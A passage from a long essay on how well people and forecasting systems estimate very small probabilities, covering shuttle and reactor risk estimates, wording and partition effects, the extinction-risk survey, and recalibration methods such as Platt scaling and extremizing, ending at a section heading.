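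The shuttles flew 135 times. *Challenger* broke up on the 25th flight and *Columbia* on the 113th. The chance of two or more losses would have been about 1 in 1.1 million if management's figure had been right, and 39 percent if the engineers' figure had been right. The actual record, exactly two losses, is about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. Two losses were therefore enough to settle this dispute, though not enough to distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 50.

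NASA also had a base rate. Feynman describes a safety officer who counted 121 failures in almost 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. The officer thought special care might lower the failure rate to 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Management's estimate implied that the shuttle was thousands of times more reliable than earlier rockets.

Estimates for nuclear reactors have been more accurate. The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) examined two American plants and put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. It used fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failures in pumps, valves and other parts whose failure rates engineers can measure.

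By the mid-2020s, the world's power reactors had run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so this estimate implies about one meltdown. There were three major accidents with core melting: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. At Fukushima, three cores melted. These are the observed rates for both technologies, with exact 95 percent intervals:

| Record | Cases | Events | Observed rate | 95% interval | Estimate |
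|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shuttle flights | 135 | 2 | 1.5% | 0.18% to 5.3% | 0.001% (management) |
| Shuttle flights after *Challenger* | 110 | 1 | 0.9% | 0.02% to 5.0% | 0.001% (management) |
| Reactor accidents | About 20,000 | 3 | 0.015% | 0.003% to 0.044% | 0.005% |
| Melted reactor cores | About 20,000 | 5 | 0.025% | 0.008% to 0.058% | 0.005% |

If the estimate is right, the chance of three or more accidents is 8 percent, so the record suggests that the estimate was too low but doesn't rule it out. Five independent meltdowns would have a chance of only 0.4 percent, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so counting accidents is more accurate than counting meltdowns. Adding up the failure rates of separate pumps and generators also understates the risk if a single flood, like the one at Fukushima, can disable all of them.

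The comparison is also unfair to the study in one respect, because neither plant it examined resembled Chernobyl's Soviet design. The United States alone had one such accident in roughly 4,000 reactor-years by the mid-2010s. If the study's estimate is right, the chance of at least one in that many reactor-years is 18 percent. But counting partial meltdowns at early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise the observed rate.

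### Why the errors run in opposite directions

A forecaster can get nearly every small probability right and still find that events she called nearly impossible happen too often. Suppose she faces 900 events with a true chance of 0.1 percent and 100 with a true chance of 50 percent. She correctly gives 0.1 percent to all 900 unlikely events, but mistakenly gives it to 10 of the others too. On average, 0.9 of the 900 unlikely events and 5 of the 10 misjudged ones will happen. That makes 5.9 out of 910, or about 0.65 percent, which is more than six times the probability she stated.

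A few mistakes distort calibration more when the stated probability is smaller. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to 910 events, and that is the true chance for all but a few she has misjudged. If about 14 happen, that is one and a half times the 9 she expected. Such mistakes may explain why the observed failure rates at 1,000 to 1 and at a million to one were similar. At both levels, most of the errors probably came from people who had misunderstood the question or remembered a false fact.

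Markets have some protection against such mistakes, because if one trader wrongly thinks an event is impossible and sells contracts on it too cheaply, others can profit by buying them. Traders have less incentive to correct a price that is too high when it is near zero, because a seller has to put up almost a dollar to earn a few cents. This would push longshot prices up on average, although it doesn't explain the sports markets where cheap contracts made money.

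Markets can still be overconfident when the outcome seems almost settled. In the weather markets, Qiu and Qiu found that favourites priced from 75 to 95 cents were overpriced in the last 12 hours before the warmest time of day, by about 10 cents at six hours. In July, bets against them won 20.7 percent of the time and returned 55 percent before fees, so the outcomes traders thought unlikely happened about one and a half times as often as the prices implied. The sample is only 184 bets and the interval for the return is very wide, but the error is in the same direction as that of Tetlock's experts.

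### Late updates and the number of questions

Many tournament forecasts below 1 percent are updates to questions that are about to close. If the question is whether a minister will resign by 31 December and the minister is still in office on the 30th, a forecast of 0.1 percent takes little skill. A large number of these easy forecasts can hide serious errors in the difficult ones.

Suppose 100 questions each stay open for up to 100 days, and each event has a 10 percent chance of happening, spread evenly over that time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who updates every day will give probabilities below 1 percent on the last nine days. About 91 questions will still be open by then, so the forecaster will make about 820 forecasts below 1 percent. On average, about four of these forecasts will be followed by the event.

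Suppose the same forecaster also gives 1 percent to 100 other events, months in advance, and 10 of them happen, so these forecasts were too low by a factor of ten. If a tester pools all 920 forecasts, the forecaster expected about 5 to be followed by an event, and about 14 were. The error then appears to be less than threefold, and daily updates on more of the easy questions would make it look even smaller.

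Repeated forecasts of the same event can also make a record look worse than it is. If 1,000 people say 0.5 percent in the last week and the event then happens, the tester counts 1,000 failures from one surprise. Moore and colleagues' 38,600 forecasts of 100 percent were right 84 percent of the time. If the forecasts were independent, the 95 percent interval around that rate would be about 0.4 percentage points either side. But they covered only 344 questions, so even if each question had contributed equally and independently, the interval would be about 4 points either side. Mellers and colleagues describe over a million forecasts from the whole project, on just over 500 questions.

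In the Good Judgment data, forecasts above 95 percent were generally no more accurate than those between 86 and 95 percent. Extreme forecasts were least accurate when people made them soon after a question opened. Early forecasts are also the ones that matter for most decisions about distant risks, so a tester should take one forecast per question at a fixed time before the deadline and report how many separate questions had forecasts of 1 percent or less.

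### Failures that people remember

People remember NASA's estimate of 1 in 100,000 because *Challenger* was lost, but few people collect similar estimates for machines that never failed. Like the list of earthquakes in low-hazard areas, a famous failure is weak evidence about calibration until the tester accounts for the cases where nothing happened.

One way to allow for selection is to ask how many similar estimates there would have to be for the failure to be unsurprising. Suppose 1,000 programmes like the shuttle each flew 135 times, with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight. The chance that any of them would lose two or more vehicles would still be only about 1 in 1,100, so selection doesn't make the management's estimate plausible.

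Another way is to start counting after the event that drew attention to the estimate. After *Challenger*, the shuttle flew 110 times and lost one vehicle. At 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of at least one loss would have been 0.11 percent, even without allowing for the safety changes NASA made after 1986.

The choice of when to stop counting also matters, because a test prompted by an accident is biased against the estimate. A critic who checked the reactor estimate just after Fukushima would have had about 14,500 reactor-years of operation to count. If the estimate was right, the chance of three or more accidents in that time was 3.7 percent, low enough to count as evidence against it at the usual 5 percent level. The years since then without another meltdown have raised the figure to 8 percent.

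## How the wording and grouping of questions change small probabilities

A stated probability depends on how the question is asked as well as on what the forecaster believes. Leaving causes off a list, dividing an event into parts, or asking for odds instead of percentages can change the answer. These effects are often tolerable for mid-range forecasts, but they can multiply a small probability many times over.

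### Missing branches in a fault tree

The fault trees behind the 1975 reactor estimate list the ways a system can fail. If the engineers leave out a cause, the estimated probability of failure is too low unless someone notices the gap. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice such gaps, using a tree for "a car fails to start". The full version had six branches for specific kinds of cause, such as a weak battery or a fault in the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch.

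People who saw the full tree put 7.8 percent of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have raised its share to 46.8 percent, but the group gave it only 14 percent. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the share of failures due to the missing causes.

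Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. Adding detail to the tree without changing its main branches had only small effects. The choice of which items to list separately seems to matter most.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory from results like these in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

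P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

Unpacking an event means replacing it with a list of its parts. This usually reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and so raises the event's support. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students gave an average probability of 58 percent that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. Their separate averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22, 18 and 33 percent, which add up to 73. For unnatural causes, the single judgement was 32 percent and the parts added up to 53. The total for the parts was 1.66 times the single judgement for the less likely category, compared with 1.26 times for the more likely one.

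Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If a question compares one candidate with "someone else", naming the other candidates should lower the first candidate's probability. The question writer can therefore move the answer in either direction without adding information.

In support theory, doubling s(A) doubles the odds of A, whatever they were before. A probability of 50 percent rises to 67 percent, and a probability of 1 percent rises to 1.98 percent. Unpacking that multiplies s(A) by a given factor therefore shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every starting probability.

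Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997), in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*, separated two steps that the original theory had treated as one. For an event A with parts A₁ and A₂, they proposed

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Listing the ways an event could happen within one question can raise the probability people give it, and asking about each way separately can raise the total further. A forecast for "a bank failure caused by fraud, bad loans or a run" may therefore be lower than the sum of separate forecasts for the three causes, even from the same person.

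The first of these inequalities does not always hold. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) compared judgements about death from "disease" with judgements about longer descriptions of the same event. Naming typical diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, made little difference. Naming less typical ones, such as pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, followed by "or any other disease", lowered the judged probability. The weak examples probably drew attention away from the strong ones that people would otherwise have thought of. So a list of causes can bias an estimate downwards even when a catch-all phrase makes the list complete.

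### Equal shares for each category

Partition dependence is a different effect, in which stated probabilities shift towards an equal share for each category. The equal share is 50 percent with two categories and 10 percent with ten. The grammar of a question can suggest the categories even if nobody mentions them explicitly.

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people for the probability that "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week", and others for the probability that "the hottest day of the week will be Sunday". The two events are identical. But the first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is hotter or it isn't), while the second suggests seven. These are results from four of their experiments, as Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, compiled them:

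| Question | Result measured | Yes/no wording | Wording that suggests the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three events, including the hottest day | Share of answers equal to one over the number of alternatives | 19% | 49% |
| The week's warmest day is a weekday | Mean probability | 61% | 72% |
| A job applicant gets an offer | Median probability | 40% | 23% |
| One stock gains more than the other 29 in an index | Share preferring a $50 bet on this to a sure $10 | 23% | 11% |

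The equal share for the weekday question is five days out of seven, or 71 percent, which is above one half. The second wording raised the answer for this question, so it doesn't simply make people give lower numbers.

The original four experiments were small, with 42 to 144 people each. Ding and Feldman repeated them with 603 Americans recruited online. They confirmed the effect for the temperature questions, a sports question and the job applicant, though it was weaker than before. They found no consistent support for it in the two tasks about a stock beating 29 others, which had the lowest equal share, 1 in 30 (3.3 percent). The evidence is therefore weakest for the least likely events, and none of these experiments used an event with a probability below 1 percent.

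Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that partition dependence occurs because people start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. In their studies, leading experts in decision analysis still showed the bias, but it was smaller among people who knew more about the subject. Similarly, hardly anyone gives a lottery ticket a 5 percent chance of winning the jackpot, because people know roughly how bad the odds are. The bias should be strongest for unfamiliar risks, where people have no known frequency they can use to correct it.

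### Why a small pull matters so much near zero

A simple model puts numbers on this. Let p be the forecaster's underlying belief, k the number of categories and w the weight on equal shares:

stated probability = w(1/k) + (1 − w)p.

With w at 0.1, the forecaster relies almost entirely on his or her own belief. These are the probabilities the forecaster would state:

| Underlying belief | 2 categories | 10 categories | 100 categories |
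|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% | 37% | 36.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0.19% |
| 0.0001% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

The equal share adds a fixed amount, w/k, to the stated probability, and near zero this amount is much larger than the belief. On a yes/no question, a belief of 40 percent hardly changes, but a belief of 0.1 percent becomes 51 times too high. Unpacking in support theory distorts small probabilities less because it multiplies the odds. An unpacking that doubled the support for a 0.1 percent event would raise its stated probability only to 0.2 percent.

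The pull also makes very small probabilities indistinguishable in practice. The beliefs in the last two rows of the table differ by a factor of a thousand, but the answers on a yes/no question are 5.09 and 5.00 percent, which both round to 5. To keep a belief of 0.1 percent from more than doubling on a yes/no question, w would have to be below about 0.2 percent.

A weight of 0.1 may even be too low for people who know little about the subject. In the job experiment, the employer planned to make offers to 10 of 100 applicants. If the yes/no wording suggested a share of one half and the other wording a share of one tenth, the two medians imply

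0.40 − 0.23 = w(0.5 − 0.1), so w = 0.43.

This is a rough figure from two groups of 32 and 41 people, and the weaker effect in the replication suggests it is too high. Also, w may change as p shrinks, because someone who is sure an event is extremely unlikely may give equal shares no weight at all.

The model also can't explain everything in the fault-tree experiment. People who saw the full tree gave one of its seven branches 7.8 percent, so w/7 was at most 7.8 percent and w at most 0.55. Even with w at 0.55, the model predicts that people who saw the shorter tree would give about 29 percent to "all other problems", but they gave it 14 percent. Some of the drop from 46.8 percent could be a shift towards equal shares, but people must also have failed to think of the missing causes. This is compatible with Fox and Clemen's conclusion that forgetting causes could not fully account for partition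 dependence.

### Extinction risk in percentages and in odds

A far larger change appeared in a survey of the public about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it alongside the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made long-run forecasts between June and October 2022. According to a summary Williams wrote with the institute, the respondents were 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US.

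According to the institute's report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the respondents first gave their answers as percentages. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities before they answered. The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X to complete the statement that there was a "1-in-X" chance of the event. The medians were:

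| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both medians fell by almost six orders of magnitude. The tournament's groups differed much less from each other, with a median AI estimate of 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among the relevant experts.

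Neither set of public answers can be assumed to show what respondents truly believe. When the team later removed the lowest examples from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, points out that these people could be badly miscalibrated or could just be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, the number is a way of saying "very unlikely", and its exact value means little.

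A percentage box encourages whole-number answers from 0 to 100, so someone who means "unlikely, but possible" may enter 1 or 5. To express 1 in 15 million, a respondent would have to type 0.0000067. A "1 in X" box makes very small probabilities easy to enter, since each zero added to X divides the probability by ten.

The college graduates' answers to another survey question support the larger numbers, at least as a description of what these people had in mind. Their median estimate of when humanity would become extinct was the year 2500. If the risk were the same every year and the chance of extinction by 2500 were 50 percent, the chance by 2100 would be about 11 percent. At a constant yearly risk, a 1 in 15 million chance by 2100 would mean that the chance of extinction didn't reach 50 percent for about 800 million years. But asking for a year also biases answers, because it encourages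 people to picture an extinction and then choose a date for it.

We can't tell from the survey which change lowered the answers, because the format and the examples changed together. The list of examples also contained some very small numbers that could have served as anchors. A cleaner experiment would have four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or odds) and examples (shown or not shown). The respondents had also answered once before, so some may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answers were too high.

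The Forecasting Research Institute also did not give the second version to experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect in both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but as another commenter replied, an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be large. If the superforecasters' median moved by a factor of 600 instead of 600,000, it would fall from 0.38 percent to about 1 in 160,000.

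Using the median also makes the answers look more uniform than they may have been. If 51 percent of people answer 1 in 15 million and the other 49 percent answer 5 percent, the median is 1 in 15 million, but the mean is about 2.5 percent. Someone estimating an expected loss therefore needs to see the whole distribution of answers before concluding that the new format made the risk negligible.

### Asking the same question with several partitions

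The most direct test for partition dependence is to ask about the same event in several ways. One group could estimate the probability that a country's inflation will exceed 20 percent, while another divides 100 percent probability among ten ranges of inflation, with only the highest range above 20 percent. A large difference between the two groups' probabilities for inflation above 20 percent shows that the partition is affecting the answer.

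In the simple model, two partitions are enough to solve for both unknowns. A forecaster who says 5.09 percent with two categories and 1.09 percent with ten has a w of 0.1 and an underlying belief of 0.1 percent. This works only if the answers are extremely precise. If the forecaster rounds them to 5 and 1 percent, the calculated belief is zero. If the answers are 5 and 1.5 percent, it is 0.68 percent. Using several partitions is therefore a much better way to detect the bias than to remove it from a small probability.

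It may be more practical to choose a partition that distorts the answer less. In the model, dividing the alternatives into more categories can never push the answer below (1 − w)p. With w at 0.1, too many categories would make the answer at most 10 percent too low, while too few could make it fifty times too high. The extra categories have to divide the alternatives, because dividing the rare event would increase its total share. The number of categories is also limited in practice, since few people will give careful answers to a hundred of them.

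*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a similar linear model and looks for a way to reduce the bias. In such models, the equal share cancels when one answer is subtracted from another. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20 percent chance that a river will rise above 3 metres and a 19.9 percent chance that it will rise above 3.01, which implies a 0.1 percent chance that the peak will fall between the two levels. With w at 0.1, the forecaster would answer 23 and 22.91 percent to two yes/no questions about the levels. The difference is 0.09 percent, close to the implied belief, whereas a direct yes/no question about the range would give 5.09 percent. But nobody can reliably tell 23 percent from 22.91, so subtraction is more useful for ranges with a probability of several percent.

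Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, extend the linear model to online and workbook surveys, where an expert's earlier answers can also influence the next one. They use it to estimate and correct the biases. For small probabilities, this correction needs a very accurate estimate of w. A stated 5.09 percent on a yes/no question implies a belief of 0.1 percent if w is 0.10, but 0.65 percent if w is 0.09. If w is 0.102, the implied belief is negative. Randomizing the question order is an easier precaution against the influence of earlier answers, but it spreads the error across respondents without removing it from any one of them.

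Asking for a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two experiments in which people's lower and upper probabilities depended on the partition, even though a forecaster who knows nothing could honestly answer "between 0 and 100 percent" for any partition.

### Checking that the parts add up

Forecasters can easily check that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100 percent, but this check detects only some errors. Tversky and Koehler found that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite generally do add up to 100 percent. The check also doesn't detect partition dependence, because equal shares total 100 percent too. A forecaster who says 5.1 percent for an event that deserves 0.1 percent will say 94.9 percent for its opposite, so the check won't detect the error.

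The check is more useful when the tester asks about each outcome separately. Take ten outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and make each the subject of its own yes/no question. With w at 0.1, the ten answers add up to

10 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4,

or 140 percent. The excess shows that something is wrong. The usual repair is to divide every answer by 1.4, but this doesn't help much with the rare outcomes. An answer of 5.09 percent falls to 3.6, which is still 36 times the belief of 0.1 percent. Subtracting the same amount from each answer would fit the model better, though with real answers it could produce negative probabilities.

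Checking that the shares sum to 100 percent also doesn't reveal missing causes. People who saw the shortened fault tree could make their shares total 100 percent while badly underestimating what the tree left out. It helps more to have someone else list possible causes before seeing the tree, or to ask what "all other problems" might include. According to support theory, either step would raise the estimate for the omitted causes. Sloman and colleagues' result is a reason to include the most likely causes in the new list, not just unusual ones.

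### Odds scales and known risks

A "1 in N" scale lets people give very small answers without counting decimal places. Tversky and Koehler also found that the gap between people's estimate for a whole and the sum of their estimates for its parts was smaller when they judged frequencies instead of probabilities. This gives some support for asking "in how many of 100,000 such cases?", at least when such cases exist. The extinction survey shows only that the new version lowered people's answers, which is not evidence that odds make answers more accurate.

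Known risks can help people use such a scale. In the interview, Karger asked the host for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the 1 in 50,000 or so that Karger gave as the right answer. Karger said he did not know whether such comparisons help on average.

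The choice of comparison can itself cause errors. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) asked people to estimate yearly deaths in the United States from 41 causes. Some participants were told that about 50,000 people died in motor vehicle accidents, and others that about 1,000 died from electrocution. Those given the smaller number generally gave lower estimates for the other causes. A list for testing small probabilities should therefore include several examples at each order of magnitude, and the tester should give different lists to different people. Answers that follow the lowest example on the list, as some did in the institute's follow-up, provide little information about the event.

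Comparisons can still expose answers that a forecaster would reject on reflection. A 1 in 15 million chance of human extinction by 2100 is 50 times smaller than a particular person's chance of dying from lightning, while a 5 percent chance is 15,000 times larger. A forecaster who finds the implied comparison absurd has a reason to revise the number up or down.

Researchers can test whether a question format improves accuracy by trying it on risks whose frequencies are known but unfamiliar, such as deaths from falling refrigerators. In 2024, Karger described such an experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produced more accurate small probabilities than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. Even a clear result would mainly show how well people turn a sense of rarity into a number. Death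 records supply the right answer for lightning or wasp stings, but a forecaster judging an unprecedented event also has to work out what could cause it.

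## Correcting forecasts and extending the correction below one percent

A tester who knows how a forecaster's past probabilities were wrong can adjust later ones. Statisticians call this recalibration. A few hundred resolved questions can be enough to improve mid-range forecasts noticeably, but the corrected value for a stated 0.1 percent depends mainly on which formula the tester chose to fit.

### A straight line in log-odds

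The most common correction is a straight line:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds.

Suppose a forecaster gave 10 percent to 100 events, of which 15 happened, and 90 percent to 100 others, of which 85 happened. The tester corrects this overconfidence in three steps:

1. Convert the stated probabilities to log-odds, which gives −2.20 and 2.20.
2. Find the line that matches the outcomes. The observed frequencies have log-odds of −1.73 and 1.73, so a is 0 and b is 1.73/2.20, or 0.79.
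3. Apply the line to a new forecast and convert back. A stated 20 percent has log-odds of −1.39, which become −1.09, or 25 percent.

Real records contain many different stated probabilities, so the tester chooses the a and b that give the best total logarithmic score. This is ordinary logistic regression, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling when it is used to correct forecasts. *BRcal* (2024), an R package, fits the same line and tests whether a correction is justified. The test favours the fitted line over no correction only if the total logarithmic score improves by more than ln n, which is 5.7 for n = 300 forecasts.

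Values of b below 1 move probabilities towards 50 percent, which corrects overconfidence, while values above 1 move them towards 0 or 100 percent. Every probability rises if a is positive and falls if a is negative. For a small probability p, the corrected value is roughly e^a × p^b, so a scales it by the fixed factor e^a, while the effect of b grows as p shrinks.

### Why averages are often too moderate

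One person's forecasts often need a b below 1, but the average of several people's forecasts often needs a b above 1. Moving an average away from 50 percent in this way is called extremizing, and b is then the extremizing factor. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why extremizing can help.

The first reason is that probabilities are bounded at 0 and 100 percent. Suppose the best estimate is 1 percent and three forecasters make errors that are symmetric in log-odds. One says 1 percent, one gives odds ten times lower (0.1 percent) and one gives odds ten times higher (9.2 percent). The mean of their forecasts is 3.4 percent, but taking the median or averaging the log-odds gives 1 percent.

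The second reason is that each person lacks some of the evidence and so sensibly stays closer to 50 percent. If ten people each say 60 percent for different reasons, someone who knew all ten reasons could be much more confident. Baron and colleagues assume that each forecaster multiplies the log-odds by some fraction c, so multiplying by 1/c undoes the effect. The median needs this correction too. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, the best amount of extremizing depends on how much information the forecasters share.

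Baron and colleagues fitted the factor to 80 two-outcome questions from the first year of the IARPA tournament, with a fixed at 0. The last column extends their factors to a combined forecast of 1 percent:

| Forecasts combined | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after | 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, self-rated experts | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Mean, self-rated experts | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 1 in 71,000 |
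| Median, others | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Mean, others | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 1 in 1.4 million |

The scores improved by 9 to 29 percent. These gains are slightly overstated because the team chose each factor using the same questions on which it measured the gain. But leaving out one question at a time barely changed the factors, so the improvement is probably real for questions like these. The last column is far outside the 10 to 90 percent range that IARPA's questions were meant to cover.

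Other methods change the order of the steps. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from over 1,300 experts to develop a method that averages log-odds and then extremizes the average with a single factor. Reviewing this work in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, Han and Budescu (2022) report that Turner and colleagues (2014) compared several orders and got the most accurate results by correcting each person's forecast first and then averaging the log-odds.

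The best factor varies widely in Han and Budescu's examples. For two forecasters who gave distributions for the same year's inflation in a European Central Bank survey, it was 0.62 for one and 3.91 for the other. Han and Budescu fitted each factor to a single forecast after the outcome was known, so neither can be used to correct the next forecast. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* expresses scepticism about extremizing, partly because the analyst is free to choose the factor. That freedom is a serious concern mainly when there are no separate questions of the same kind from which to estimate the factor.

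### Recalibrating language models

Forecasts by language models often benefit from the same correction. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system built from such models, calls Platt scaling essential and shows that it is equivalent to one kind of extremizing. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested it on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. They fitted the correction to earlier questions and applied it to 1,614 later ones, where it improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score by 12 percent, from 0.146 to 0.129.

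A correction factor taken from elsewhere can make forecasts worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) multiplied the log-odds of GPT-5.1's forecasts by a fixed √3, about 1.73. This made the Brier score 1.7 percent worse on a test set of 1,587 questions. It also made the forecasts less consistent with each other. For example, if the only three possible outcomes each have a probability of one third, this factor cuts each to 23 percent, so they add up to 69 percent instead of 100.

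The right correction can also differ between types of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. The paper therefore tests a version of the line with a separate *a* for each source.

Recalibration mostly improves calibration rather than discrimination. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), it cut the calibration error of four models by factors of 5 to 11 but changed the area under their receiver operating characteristic curves by at most 0.003. Judging from the reported scores, close to half of the events in that test happened, so it tested mid-range forecasting.

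These average gains are weak evidence about small probabilities. Dai and colleagues report a gain of 0.017, which is about 200 times the expected penalty for forecasting 0.1 percent when the true chance is 1 percent. A correction could therefore make every small probability ten times too low and still look like a clear success.

### Extending the line

A tester can apply the fitted line to any probability, including ones far smaller than those in the record. With a at 0, this is what two plausible values of b do:

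| Stated probability | Corrected, b = 0.8 | Corrected, b = 1.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 6.7% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 0.40% | 6.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.40% | 0.025% | 16 |
| 0.01% | 0.063% | 0.0016% | 40 |

This range for b is realistic. Suppose a calibrated forecaster answers 500 independent questions, with probabilities spread evenly from 10 to 90 percent. The standard error of b is about 0.1, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.2. The tester would have no evidence of miscalibration, but couldn't rule out that a forecast of 0.1 percent should be four times higher or four times lower.

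More mid-range questions would narrow the interval. About 1,850 would be enough to estimate the correction at 0.1 percent to within a factor of two, far fewer than the 9,060 forecasts of 0.1 percent needed to detect a doubled rate directly. But the number is smaller only because this method assumes that the line stays straight below 10 percent, which mid-range questions can't test.

Extremizing has much larger effects. A factor of 2.5, which Baron and colleagues use to illustrate their method, turns 40 percent into 27 percent and 10 percent into 0.4 percent. It turns 1 percent into about 1 in 100,000 and 0.1 percent into 1 in 32 million. If 1 percent was correct, extremizing it adds only 0.0001 to the expected Brier score but 0.059 to the expected logarithmic score.

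The effect of extremizing also depends on the point from which the forecast is moved. Forecasters who lack information about a rare event should stay close to its base rate, not to 50 percent. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) accordingly defines extremizing as a move away from the overall average, and *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes it as a move away from a prior probability. Suppose the base rate is 0.1 percent and the average forecast is 1 percent. The forecasters have evidence that the event is more likely than usual, so pooling their evidence should raise the probability. Multiplying the forecast's log-odds distance from the base rate by 2.5 raises it to 24 percent, whereas multiplying its distance from 50 percent by the same factor lowers it to 1 in 100,000.

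Han and Budescu use a related correction for forecasts divided among k categories, moving probabilities away from 1/k instead of 50 percent. With a factor of 2, a stated 1 percent falls to 0.01 percent with two categories and 0.08 percent with nine, but stays at 1 percent with a hundred. The correction therefore depends on how someone divided the question into categories, as the stated probability often does.

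### A floor instead of a line

Another simple correction assumes that a forecaster occasionally makes a complete mistake. Suppose that in a share e of cases the forecaster misreads the question and gives the probability of the opposite outcome. The corrected probability is then

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

No forecast can fall below e, so e acts as a floor. With e at 1 percent, a stated 10 percent becomes 10.8 percent, which is also what the line gives with b at 0.96. The two corrections stay within 0.3 percentage points of each other from 10 to 90 percent, but then they separate:

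| Stated probability | Line, b = 0.96 | Floor, e = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30.7% | 30.4% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 1.1% |
| 0.0001% | 0.00017% | 1.0% |

A tester can barely distinguish this floor from no correction using mid-range questions. At the usual 5 percent false-positive rate, the tester would need about 27,000 questions, with forecasts spread evenly from 10 to 90 percent, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the floor. About 300 forecasts of 0.1 percent would give a similar chance, because the floor makes those events eleven times as common as stated.

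Two correction methods can have similar average scores but differ greatly near zero. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression, which replaces Platt scaling's straight line with a series of steps that never go down. On 4,974 questions, their Brier scores were 0.0757 and 0.0756. But if none of the events with the lowest forecasts happened, isotonic regression corrects those forecasts to exactly zero, which Platt scaling never does to a positive probability.

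In the Good Judgment data described earlier, a straight line seems to be wrong at the extremes. A line with a positive b leaves forecasts of 0 and 100 percent unchanged, because their log-odds are infinite, but the forecasts of 100 percent were right only 84 percent of the time. A single floor doesn't fit either, because the 16 percent floor that would match those forecasts would turn 95 percent into 81, while the observed frequency was 90. Analysts often avoid infinite log-odds by replacing zero with a tiny number such as one in a million, but the correction then depends on the number they choose.

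### The chance that the argument is wrong

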